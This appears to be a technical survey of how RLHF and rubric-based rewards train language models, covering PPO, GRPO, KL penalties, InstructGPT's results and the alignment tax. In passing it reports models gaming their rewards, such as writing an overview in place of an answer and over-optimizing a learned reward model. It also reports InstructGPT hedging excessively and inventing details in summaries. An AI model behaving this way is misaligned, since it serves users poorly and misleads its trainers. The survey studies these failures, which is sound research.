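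*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used an AI model instead of people to compare responses. Small models first wrote responses of varying quality to 130,000 WildChat instructions. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then turned the ways these responses could fail into weighted yes-or-no questions. The same model used each question to score pairs of responses from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, repeating the scoring 25 times to reduce randomness. A small program checked items such as required keywords. The higher-scoring response in each pair became the preferred one, and the seven-billion-parameter model was trained on the clearest 40% of pairs using DPO.

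Early versions learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer. To correct this, the researchers added one item to every checklist to check whether the response addressed the request directly and suited its context.

They compared the result with training on pairs ranked by either Skywork, a leading reward model, or the same large Qwen model without a checklist. The first three tests in the table check whether answers satisfy stated constraints, and the last two measure how often a judge prefers them over GPT-4's answers on more general requests.

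| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| AI judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| AI judge with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The AI judge needed the checklists, because without them it made the model worse on every test. But the paper's title overstates the result. Skywork's preferences produced a better model than the checklists did on both general tests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, and Skywork was also better at predicting which of two responses people prefer. Checklists worked best when users had spelled out their requirements, making their intent explicit.

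AI-written rubrics fall short on unstated requirements. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of responses, including pairs in which the worse response was longer or better formatted. They had experts write rubrics from the instruction alone. A request for a walking tour for elderly people, for example, implies rest breaks and accessible routes. AI models using their own rubrics picked the response people preferred in 47% to 60% of pairs. With the experts' rubrics, the same models did so in 73% to 85%. Generating more rubrics or refining them repeatedly did not close the gap.

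An AI-written rubric can reverse a verdict. In one case, a user wanted code that would convert any database query from one language to another and "handle all the cases", which is not realistic. Under the experts' rubric, a response had to state honestly what the code could cover. The AI took the instruction literally and wrote a rubric that required particular programming tools, so the judge preferred a response that falsely claimed to handle everything.

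In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) have experts work out the user's intent before writing grading criteria. The experts read several model responses to a prompt, then restate in their own words what the user wants and why. In one example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarizing an economics article in Spanish. A rubric that took the request literally would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary, even though the user is well past that level. The experts also test each criterion on the AI judge by editing a response so that the correct verdict changes, then checking that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation until the expert defined the term more narrowly.

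After training on about 900 such prompts, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model satisfied 73.4% of criteria on unseen prompts, up from 57.9%. This was almost level with a Qwen model some 60 times larger that hadn't had this training. The smaller model also gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF, an instruction-following test with rubrics by other experts, and 10.1 on a test of longer conversations. The figures come from a single training run, and all the authors work for Surge AI, which sells human-written data of this kind. They also didn't train the same model on AI-written rubrics for comparison, so the case for paying experts rests mostly on the results from RubricBench.

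Some variants use less human work. *AdvancedIF* (2025), which introduced that test, also trains one model to write rubrics and another to check responses against them. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) builds rubrics and checking programs from each prompt alone. It also reports that Rubicon, an earlier model trained on a large bank of rubrics, improved at open-ended writing but got worse at following precise instructions on IFEval. According to *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), the field is generally adopting rubric rewards for tasks whose answers a program can't verify.

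### Which of these are human feedback

In the strict sense, RLHF means fitting a reward model to human comparisons. Using heart reactions departs from this definition only slightly, since people still judge the responses and a reward model still learns from their judgements. Han and colleagues nonetheless describe their method as a move from "human feedback" to "user feedback", to stress that the judgements come from users. Users' follow-up messages are also human feedback, but learning from them without a reward model is a different method.

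With expert rubrics, a person decides what a good response to a given request must contain, and an AI grader checks whether each response contains it. The rubric is human guidance, but no person reviews the responses during training, so a bad answer that satisfies every item can be rewarded without anyone noticing. With AI-written checklists, AI models both write the criteria and check the responses, which is usually called AI feedback. Human preferences then affect the reward only through what the AI grader learned in its own earlier training.

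Even AI feedback tends to rely on human judgements. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward in which AI graders penalize faults such as padding and unwarranted refusals, and the developers weighted each penalty by how often human labellers confirmed the fault. They also found that the qualities people value most in an answer change over time, so they have to keep collecting human judgements to recalibrate the AI graders.

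## How reinforcement learning changes the fine-tuned model

Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to make some of the fine-tuned model's responses more likely and others less likely. Much of the training method is designed to limit this change, because the scores are most reliable for responses like the ones labellers compared.

### One training round

A round begins with a prompt and no example answer. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 customer prompts at this stage, with no demonstrations or rankings attached. The policy generates a response one token at a time, and the reward model scores the finished text. The training program then subtracts the KL penalty, which for a single response is

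β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π_ref is the reference model. The penalty is positive if the policy gives the response a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives a lower one. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two models agree exactly.

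Suppose the three responses to the contract prompt are the only possible ones. The reference model gives a probability of 0.60 to A, the legal paraphrase, 0.30 to B, the plain explanation, and 0.10 to C, the advice to see a lawyer. Their rewards are 0, 2 and −1, as before. Partway through training, the policy's probabilities for A, B and C are 0.42, 0.50 and 0.08. With β set to 1, the penalty for sampling B is log(0.50/0.30), or 0.51, which lowers its reward from 2 to 1.49. A and C are less probable than they were in the reference model, so their penalties are negative and their rewards rise, from 0 to 0.36 for A and from −1 to −0.78 for C.

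Next, the program estimates the response's advantage, which is how much better it did than expected. The policy's average reward after the penalty is 0.83, so B has an advantage of 0.66, A of −0.48 and C of −1.61. The update is

θ ← θ + η × advantage × ∇ log π(y | x)

which makes B more probable if the policy sampled B, and makes A or C less probable if it sampled one of those. SFT fits the same formula, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out, with the multiplier fixed at 1 and the text coming from a dataset instead of the policy. A multiplier that can be negative lets training push the model away from its own bad answers.

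Subtracting the expected reward from each reward makes the updates much less noisy without changing their average direction. If every reward were 100 points higher and the program subtracted nothing, each update would greatly raise the probability of whatever response the policy had sampled, however poor it was.

Ouyang and colleagues trained on 256,000 sampled responses, about eight per prompt, in 500 batches of 512.

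### PPO: judging tokens and limiting each update

*Safe RLHF* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which every token receives its own share of the KL penalty but only the last token receives the reward model's score. That single score doesn't show which of perhaps a hundred tokens were responsible for it.

PPO handles this with a value function, a second network that predicts, at each position in the response, how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage is roughly the change in that prediction after the token is added, plus any reward or penalty on the token itself. Suppose the prediction is 1.2 just before the explanation states the notice period. Writing "ninety" might raise the prediction to 1.6, while writing "thirty" might lower it to 0.3. Training then sharply reduces the probability of "thirty" and barely changes that of the polite opening, whereas SFT weights every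 token equally. This works only if the reward model penalises the wrong figure and the value function has learned to predict that penalty. In practice, PPO blends predictions from several tokens ahead, a technique called generalized advantage estimation.

The other part of PPO, clipping, deals with a problem of reusing data. Generating responses is slow, so the program makes several updates from each batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that produced the responses. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that repeated updates on the same data often changed a policy so much that they ruined it. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy generated the batch, and maximises

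min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2, as it was for InstructGPT. If "ninety" had a probability of 0.60 and a positive advantage, raising its probability improves the objective only up to 0.72. Above 0.72 the objective is flat, so there is no gradient to raise it further. A token with a probability of 0.05 and a negative advantage similarly has no gradient to lower it further once it drops below 0.04. Taking the minimum matters when an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction. If the probability of "ninety" had dropped to 0.40, the unclipped term would be the smaller of the two, and its gradient would raise the probability again.

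Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random. The networks were tiny and controlled robots, so we can infer little about language models from the exact figures.

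RLHF uses both clipping and a KL penalty because they restrict different things. Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch, but 500 small moves in the same direction could still add up to a large one. The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved in total from a fixed model.

### GRPO: comparing a response with its siblings

PPO takes a lot of computing resources to run. Lambert's chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, in the same book, lists four models that it needs at once: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and the value function. The value function is also hard to train because it has to predict a score at every token, while the training data has a score only at the end.

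*DeepSeekMath*, from DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to do without it. The policy samples a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the expected reward:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Ten responses to the contract prompt might include six like A, three like B and one like C. Their average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.02, so each B gets an advantage of 1.46, each A gets −0.49 and C gets −1.46. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss.

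This method suits reward models well because their scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt, and those are the only answers GRPO compares. The drawback is that every token in a response receives the same advantage. If a clear explanation contains the wrong notice period but still scores above the group's average, the update reinforces "thirty" along with everything else. Good estimates also take many samples, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.

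As Lambert discusses, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences between responses. If ten responses differ by only a few hundredths of a point, those differences end up counting as much as the gap between B and C. With a learned reward model, gaps that small may well be noise. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, but Lambert notes a drawback for mathematics, where a question the model almost always gets wrong can be the most instructive one in the batch.

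Developers soon applied GRPO beyond mathematics. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it brought a general-purpose model closer to human preferences and raised benchmark scores, especially where there was little SFT data. Developers who train models on problems with checkable answers now often drop the KL penalty. Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations still included the penalty in 2026, presumably because a learned reward is easier to exploit than a program that checks answers.

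### InstructGPT's full objective

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT to maximise

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

where E stands for an average. The first average is over customers' prompts x and the policy's responses y, and the second is over passages z from GPT-3's pretraining text. They set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8.

The reward, r, represents what users want, as far as labellers could judge it. The KL term helps keep that reward reliable by discouraging the policy from writing text that an SFT model would hardly ever write. Labellers had mostly compared responses from SFT models, so the reward model's scores for such text are guesswork, and training the policy to maximize them can raise its score while its answers get worse (over-optimization). The reference model was a separate SFT model, which Ouyang and colleagues trained for only two epochs with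 some pretraining text mixed in.

The pretraining term protects abilities that customers' prompts seldom require. Without it, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax". Adding the term reduced the losses on every test and hardly affected labellers' preferences, though the model still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

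When the researchers raised β to strengthen the KL penalty, the reward dropped sharply and the reading scores never fully recovered. Using GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results. This is probably because the KL penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, so a policy can stay close to the reference model on those prompts while changing on other inputs.

Even so, reinforcement learning seems to disturb a model's other abilities less than SFT does. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) in which how much a model forgot depended closely on its KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning reached the same performance on the new task with less divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the difference to the source of the training text. A policy that learns from its own responses trains only on text to which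 it already assigns fairly high probability, while demonstrations can be arbitrarily far from what it would have written.

This training took little computing power by the standards of 2022. Training the 175-billion-parameter SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. PPO with the pretraining term took 60, and the original training of GPT-3 had taken 3,640. Reinforcement learning used about twelve times as much computing power as SFT but less than 2% as much as pretraining. Part of the extra computation came from the pretraining term, which used eight passages for every response the policy generated. Ouyang and colleagues saved computing power by using six-billion-parameter reward and value models for policies of every size.

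### The ideal result

If training could find the best possible policy for a given reward and β, a short formula would describe it. For one prompt, leaving out the pretraining term, the objective is to maximise

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise:

Σ π(y) [log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the bracket equals log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))). The expression in the denominator is almost a probability distribution, but its values don't add up to 1. Let Z be their sum, and define

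π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to minimise is then the KL divergence of π from π*, minus log Z. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, under which each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

For the contract prompt with β = 1, the three products are 0.60 × 1, 0.30 × 7.39 and 0.10 × 0.37, which add up to 2.85. Dividing each by 2.85 gives the last column of the table. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

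| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Ideal with β = 4 | Ideal with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: legal paraphrase | 0 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| B: plain explanation | 2 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| C: see a lawyer | −1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

At β = 4, the paraphrase is still the most common answer, even though the reward model predicts that labellers would choose the plain explanation 88% of the time. At β = 1, the plain explanation is by far the most common, but the policy still gives the paraphrase about one time in five. Always giving the plain explanation would earn a higher reward, but subtracting the KL penalty of 1.20 would leave 0.80, compared with 1.05 for the ideal policy and 0.50 for the unchanged reference model. Under the ideal policy, each of the three responses has the same reward after its penalty, 1.05, so every advantage is zero and further updates don't change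 the policy.

Real training runs use far smaller values of β. InstructGPT's value of 0.02 would multiply the odds of B over A by e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, so the ideal policy would practically never give the paraphrase. A run of 500 clipped batches presumably stops well short of that policy, so the length of training matters at least as much as the size of the penalty.

### Shifting weight or learning something new

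The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so a response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. A one-in-a-million response, such as an explanation that also works out the last date for cancelling, will almost certainly not appear in eight samples. On this account, reinforcement learning mostly shifts probability towards responses the SFT model could already give.

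*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes the training of Anthropic's early assistants, which had up to 52 billion parameters. For much of training, the reward was roughly linear in the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

Their explanation is that the policy changes only a little. For a small change, the reward rises in proportion to the change, because the starting model had not been tuned for that reward. The KL divergence rises with the square of the change, because it starts from its minimum of zero. The reward gained is therefore proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. The contract example shows the same pattern. The β = 4 policy raises the average reward by 0.28 over the reference model, at a KL divergence of 0.035. The β = 1 policy raises it by 1.04, at a KL divergence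 of 0.49. The divergence is 14 times as large and the gain is 3.75 times as large, which is close to the square root of 14.

Bai and colleagues suggest that the straight part of the curves could be where training only focuses the model on behaviour it already has, though they say the distinction between this and teaching new skills may be ill-defined. They also observe that the curves resemble the effect of sampling many responses from the starting model and keeping the best, which does not teach the model anything.

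*DeepSeekMath* (2024) offers more direct evidence. Reinforcement learning raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on one set of mathematics problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on a harder one. When the model answered each question many times, the majority answer was right more often than before reinforcement learning, but the share of questions with at least one right answer did not rise. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The paper suggests that the range of problems may not have grown because training used only questions from the SFT data and a simple way of sampling answers, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can never extend that range.

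It can go further in at least three ways. One is that small changes in the probability of each token compound over a long response. A KL divergence of 30 over a 300-token answer means that each token is, on average, about a tenth more probable than under the reference model, but the whole answer is typically about ten trillion times more probable. Any exact wording of that length is improbable, so much of this increase may reflect changes in phrasing. But an increase this large also leaves room for answers that combine familiar steps in a way the SFT model would practically never have produced.

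Training also changes which responses the policy is likely to sample next. If the policy learns early on to mention the cancellation deadline, responses that go on to calculate the date become less rare, so the reward model is more likely to score one. A series of modest gains can lead to an answer the policy was very unlikely to produce at the start, provided each step earns a higher reward.

Training on one prompt also affects the policy's answers to others. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet the model could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. GPT-3 could also do these things with careful prompting, so training partly made existing abilities easier to reach. Lambert describes a stronger example, a 2025 navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues. The researchers trained models to follow routes through city streets using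 directions such as north and east, then tested them with left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the unfamiliar version from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT cut it to 1.3%. However, each move in that task is either right or wrong, and a reward model's score for an explanation of a contract is a much less certain guide.

### Repeated rounds with fresh comparisons

As the policy improves, it produces better responses than most of those the reward model was trained on. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model became less reliable at high scores, and attributed this to having too few comparisons in that range. To fix this, they collected more comparisons of responses from the improved models.

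Crowdworkers chatted with an assistant about whatever they liked and, at each turn, chose the more helpful of two replies. They were therefore judging replies to their own requests, unlike InstructGPT's labellers. The first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons came from a model without RLHF. Another 52,000 came from a system that generated several replies, usually 16, and kept the one with the highest score. The last 22,000 came from RLHF models that Anthropic updated roughly once a week for about five weeks. At each update, Anthropic added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new policy, rather than continuing to train the previous policy.

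Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models, but these had also learned from more data and with better settings. To separate the effects, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings and equal amounts of data, one on the 44,000 early comparisons and the other on about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers preferred the second. This shows that comparisons of better responses are more useful for training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, since a third of the mixture came from the system that picked the best of several replies. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the crowdworkers may also have become better judges during the project.

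*DeepSeekMath* describes a related scheme that continues from the previous policy. After each round, the reward model trains on new responses and a 10% share of old data, and the current policy becomes the new reference model. Resetting the reference loosens the KL penalty. If the rewards stay the same, each ideal round multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward/β) again, so four rounds at β = 4 give the same result as one round at β = 1, with B at 0.78.

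New comparisons also become harder to use. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time for the earliest responses, 70% for replies selected as the best of several, and 67% for responses from the weekly models. Good answers are harder to rank than bad ones, and they become more alike because RLHF concentrates probability on fewer responses. A reward model learns very little about which kind of explanation the customer needs from two nearly identical explanations of a renewal clause. Anthropic partly countered this by showing crowdworkers several versions of the model at once, including snapshots from earlier in training.

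## How much RLHF improves the following of intent

Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model trained with SFT alone about 73% of the time. That is a large improvement, though smaller than the one usually quoted for InstructGPT, which is measured against GPT-3 before any fine-tuning. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from following users' intent more closely, because people also prefer fuller or better-written answers.

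### Separating RLHF from supervised fine-tuning

Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so every test prompt came from a customer whose prompts were not used in training. They measured each model by how often labellers preferred its answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which they chose as the baseline because it performed near the middle of the range.

In direct comparisons, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a few-shot prefix, which is text placed before the request to get a base model to follow instructions. Two researchers had each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and they used the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score. So a couple of hours' work on a prompt removed a good part of InstructGPT's advantage.

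The test prompts may have favoured InstructGPT, since customers wrote them for its early versions. But the results were much the same on prompts that customers wrote for GPT-3. Labellers who had produced no training data also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

In the best-known result, labellers preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. This is a poor measure of RLHF's effect, because the smaller model had been through SFT as well as RLHF, while GPT-3 had been through neither. The paper's charts show a clear improvement at each step from plain GPT-3 to GPT-3 with the prefix, then to the SFT models, and then to the RLHF models, and only the last improvement is due to RLHF. InstructGPT's win rate against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model was 73.4%.

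Even that figure doesn't come from a clean before-and-after test. The RLHF models were trained on labellers' rankings as well as demonstrations, so some of the gain may reflect more human data. The reinforcement learning runs also started from the two-epoch SFT model, but the resulting models were compared with the 16-epoch one, which was probably the stronger of the two given its high reward-model score.

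Tests of the models OpenAI sold as InstructGPT are even weaker evidence. The LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* points out that two of these models, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, learned from the same human feedback by a "similar but slightly different" method, which apparently was not RLHF in the technical sense.

### Whether the answers fitted the request

A labeller's preference for one answer over another doesn't show why they preferred it, so the labellers' yes-or-no judgements of each answer are a closer measure of whether it follows the user's intent. Compared with GPT-3, the RLHF models more often attempted the user's task and more often obeyed explicit constraints. They also made things up less often on what Ouyang and colleagues call closed-domain tasks, such as summaries, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. InstructGPT's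 answers to these tasks contained invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

These comparisons with GPT-3 again include whatever SFT contributed. For some measures, OpenAI's announcement also gives results for the SFT models, combining the different model sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented information on closed-domain tasks | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
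| Answer appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

The announcement's figure for how often InstructGPT made things up is a little lower than the paper's 21%, but on either figure the SFT models did so far less often than the RLHF models. SFT produced the whole improvement over GPT-3, and RLHF then reversed some of it. One possible reason is that the RLHF models gave longer answers, which have more room for unsupported detail. Ouyang and colleagues suspected on other evidence that their SFT model sometimes gave very short or degenerate responses. The labelling rules could also have contributed, since labellers put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when they produced the training data. Someone who pastes in a contract and reads about a cancellation fee that isn't in it has been badly served, however helpful the rest of the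 answer is.

TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, shows the reverse pattern, with RLHF improving the score much more than SFT. When the largest models were given the questions in a plain question-and-answer format, 25% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 27% after SFT and 69% for InstructGPT. So RLHF made the model less likely to repeat a popular myth but, compared with SFT, more likely to add something to a summary that the source didn't contain, a difference that a single figure for truthfulness would hide.

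SFT also accounts for most of the gain in appropriateness, about seven of the nine percentage points.

### Transfer to code and French, and simple mistakes

Ouyang and colleagues gave examples of InstructGPT following instructions outside its main training data, but did not measure this ability. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote a story in French. When asked what a list does in a piece of code, GPT-3 offered four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave a nearly correct explanation. The researchers chose the prompts to show particular behaviours, but did not select among the outputs. They also reported that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages, and that GPT-3 answered the question about code roughly half the time. The examples include no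 SFT model, so they can't show which stage of training produced the difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

InstructGPT could still accept a question's false premise. When someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that the sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The labelling guidance covered false premises, saying for instance that a question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail should get the reply that she didn't. But few training prompts contained a false premise, and Ouyang and colleagues think the model failed to generalize from so few.

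InstructGPT also hedged too much, as in its answer about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, and it performed worse when a request contained several constraints. "List 10 movies made in the 1930's set in France" specifies a number, a decade and a place, and an answer can satisfy two of them and still be useless. The model also struggled to write summaries in a set number of sentences. Missing such constraints is a failure to follow explicit intent. Ouyang and colleagues believed they could greatly reduce the false-premise and hedging errors by having people search for prompts that cause the model to fail and adding those prompts to the training data.

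### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues worried about the alignment tax, the loss of skill on public tests, partly because developers may skip training a model to follow intent if that training makes it less capable. The loss can also directly affect how well a model follows intent. A user who asks for a translation wants an accurate one, so a model that translates badly fails them even if it interprets the request correctly.

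The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on two reading tests, SQuAD and DROP, and on French-to-English translation. Each model was tested with and without worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, no examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
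| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation, no examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Translation, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Some of the loss came before RLHF. On DROP without examples, SFT had already cut the score from 27.5 to 15.8. Much of that drop was probably due to format. The reading tests score an answer by its overlap with a short reference, such as "25 to 44" for a question about which age group was the second largest. A full sentence containing those words would be a good reply to a person, but if nine of its words were counted and only three were in the reference, it would earn about half marks. Worked examples show the model that a short answer is wanted, and with them the SFT model did as well as GPT-3.

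The format explanation works less well for PPO. With worked examples, the PPO model was still about 8 points behind GPT-3 on DROP, 18 on SQuAD and 13 on translation. Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts seems to have damaged the skills themselves, or at least made them much harder to bring out with examples.

Mixing pretraining text into RLHF training restored much of the lost benchmark performance. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a weight γ of 20 or more on the pretraining term recovered the lost reading scores. In the largest model, the mixture closed the gap on SQuAD when the prompt included examples, and closed most of it on DROP and translation.

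### Summaries that beat their own training examples

SFT trains a model to imitate demonstrations, not to do better than the people who wrote them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, shows this limit, which isn't visible in InstructGPT's results. The project used Reddit posts and the short summaries that the posters had written for them. People compared the posters' summaries with ones generated by models. They preferred a supervised model's summaries 43% of the time, so imitation had come close to its examples without matching them. They preferred the summaries of an RLHF model one tenth the size 61% of the time.

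The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of the post, and this accounted for about a third of their advantage at 6.7 billion parameters. Whether a longer summary is better depends on why the reader wants one. As with InstructGPT, the researchers did not train a supervised model on demonstrations that cost as much as the comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show whether paying people to write better summaries would have achieved the same result.

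OpenAI's web page *Learning to summarize with human feedback* says that RLHF models that had learned to summarize only from Reddit posts also produced excellent summaries of news articles. With length taken into account, labellers rated the 6.7-billion-parameter model's news summaries above the human-written reference summaries.

### Unfamiliar requests and lost variety

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) tested transfer more systematically. The study compared SFT and PPO versions of Meta's LLaMA 7B, using GPT-4 instead of people as the judge. For instruction following, it used three sets of prompts: one similar to the training prompts, one from a variety of other datasets, and one of instructions with several steps that often built on one another.

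The PPO model did better than the SFT model on all three test sets. Both models' performance fell by about the same amount from the first set to the second, although the PPO model's win rate against the SFT model in direct comparisons rose by about 3.5 percentage points. On the multi-step instructions, the SFT model's performance fell much further than the PPO model's. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this is why RLHF models seem so much better in everyday use, where requests are often unlike anything in the training data. On summarization, however, the performance of SFT and PPO models fell about equally when they were moved from Reddit to news, so the evidence that PPO handles unfamiliar inputs better comes mainly from one difficult test set.

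Researchers also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, without reinforcement learning. On summaries, the chosen answers beat the PPO model's. On instructions, they beat the SFT model's usual answers but lost to the PPO model's. In both cases, the SFT model could already write better answers than it usually gave.

Theoretical results on this are more limited so far. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that, under certain conditions, the error RLHF makes on new data shrinks at least in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so halving the bound takes four times the data. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that covers the features that matter. A request unlike any in the training data may well violate the second assumption.

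The PPO model was more reliable than the SFT model, but its summaries were less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from each model and found the PPO model's much more alike, both in wording and on a measure of similarity in meaning. A third measure, which counts how often sentences contradict or imply each other, showed no real difference. The PPO model's summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. A stronger KL penalty, which might be expected to restore variety by keeping the policy closer to the SFT model, reduced it further and, as expected, lowered performance.

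The researchers found no meaningful loss of variety in the instruction-following models, possibly because their measures work best on short texts. A later paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished answers, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, says that RLHF can also harm a model's calibration, the match between the probability it gives an answer and how often that answer is right. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) is about models that collapse onto default perspectives and become harder to steer from the prompt.

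A narrower range of answers mostly helps a user whose request has one sensible reading, but it is a drawback for someone who wants ten different openings for a story or whose request most people would misread.

### Implied meaning at each stage of training

*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than these experiments to directly testing whether preference training helps a model see what people mean but don't say. Each test item gives a short scene and two replies that convey the same fact in different ways. In one item, a colleague asks, "Are you going to the gym?" One speaker answers that he has been slacking off and needs to catch up, and the other asks whether he ever does anything else on a Friday. The model has to explain what the speaker is trying to do and why someone might choose that reply over the other.

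GPT-4o wrote the items and reference explanations, and three authors kept only the 650 of 1,298 items that all three approved. GPT-4.1 then judged which of two models had better explained the speaker's intent. The paper's abstract uses the term RLHF, but the preference-trained models were trained with DPO, so the results show what training on preferences can do, not what reinforcement learning adds.

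| Model | SFT preferred to base | DPO preferred to SFT |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 43.2% | 92.3% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 73.7% | 68.0% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 61.3% | 90.4% |

The DPO version won every comparison, by the widest margins in the two largest models. SFT helped in all but one case, where the judge slightly preferred the base model. The judge gave a reason for each verdict, and the most common one at both stages was that the winning explanation went beyond the literal meaning to the speaker's goal. After DPO, more of the wins came from awareness of social roles and politeness.

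Base models still did moderately well. With URIAL's prompt in front of the question, those with seven or eight billion parameters averaged around 6 out of 10, against 8 or more for most DPO models. Yu and colleagues also reran an older yes-or-no test of implied meaning, such as answering "I had a really busy weekend" when asked whether a report is finished. GPT-3 had scored 57.7%, not far above guessing. The base version of OLMo-2 32B scored 75.5%, so better pretraining accounted for much of the ability that earlier researchers had credited to fine-tuning.

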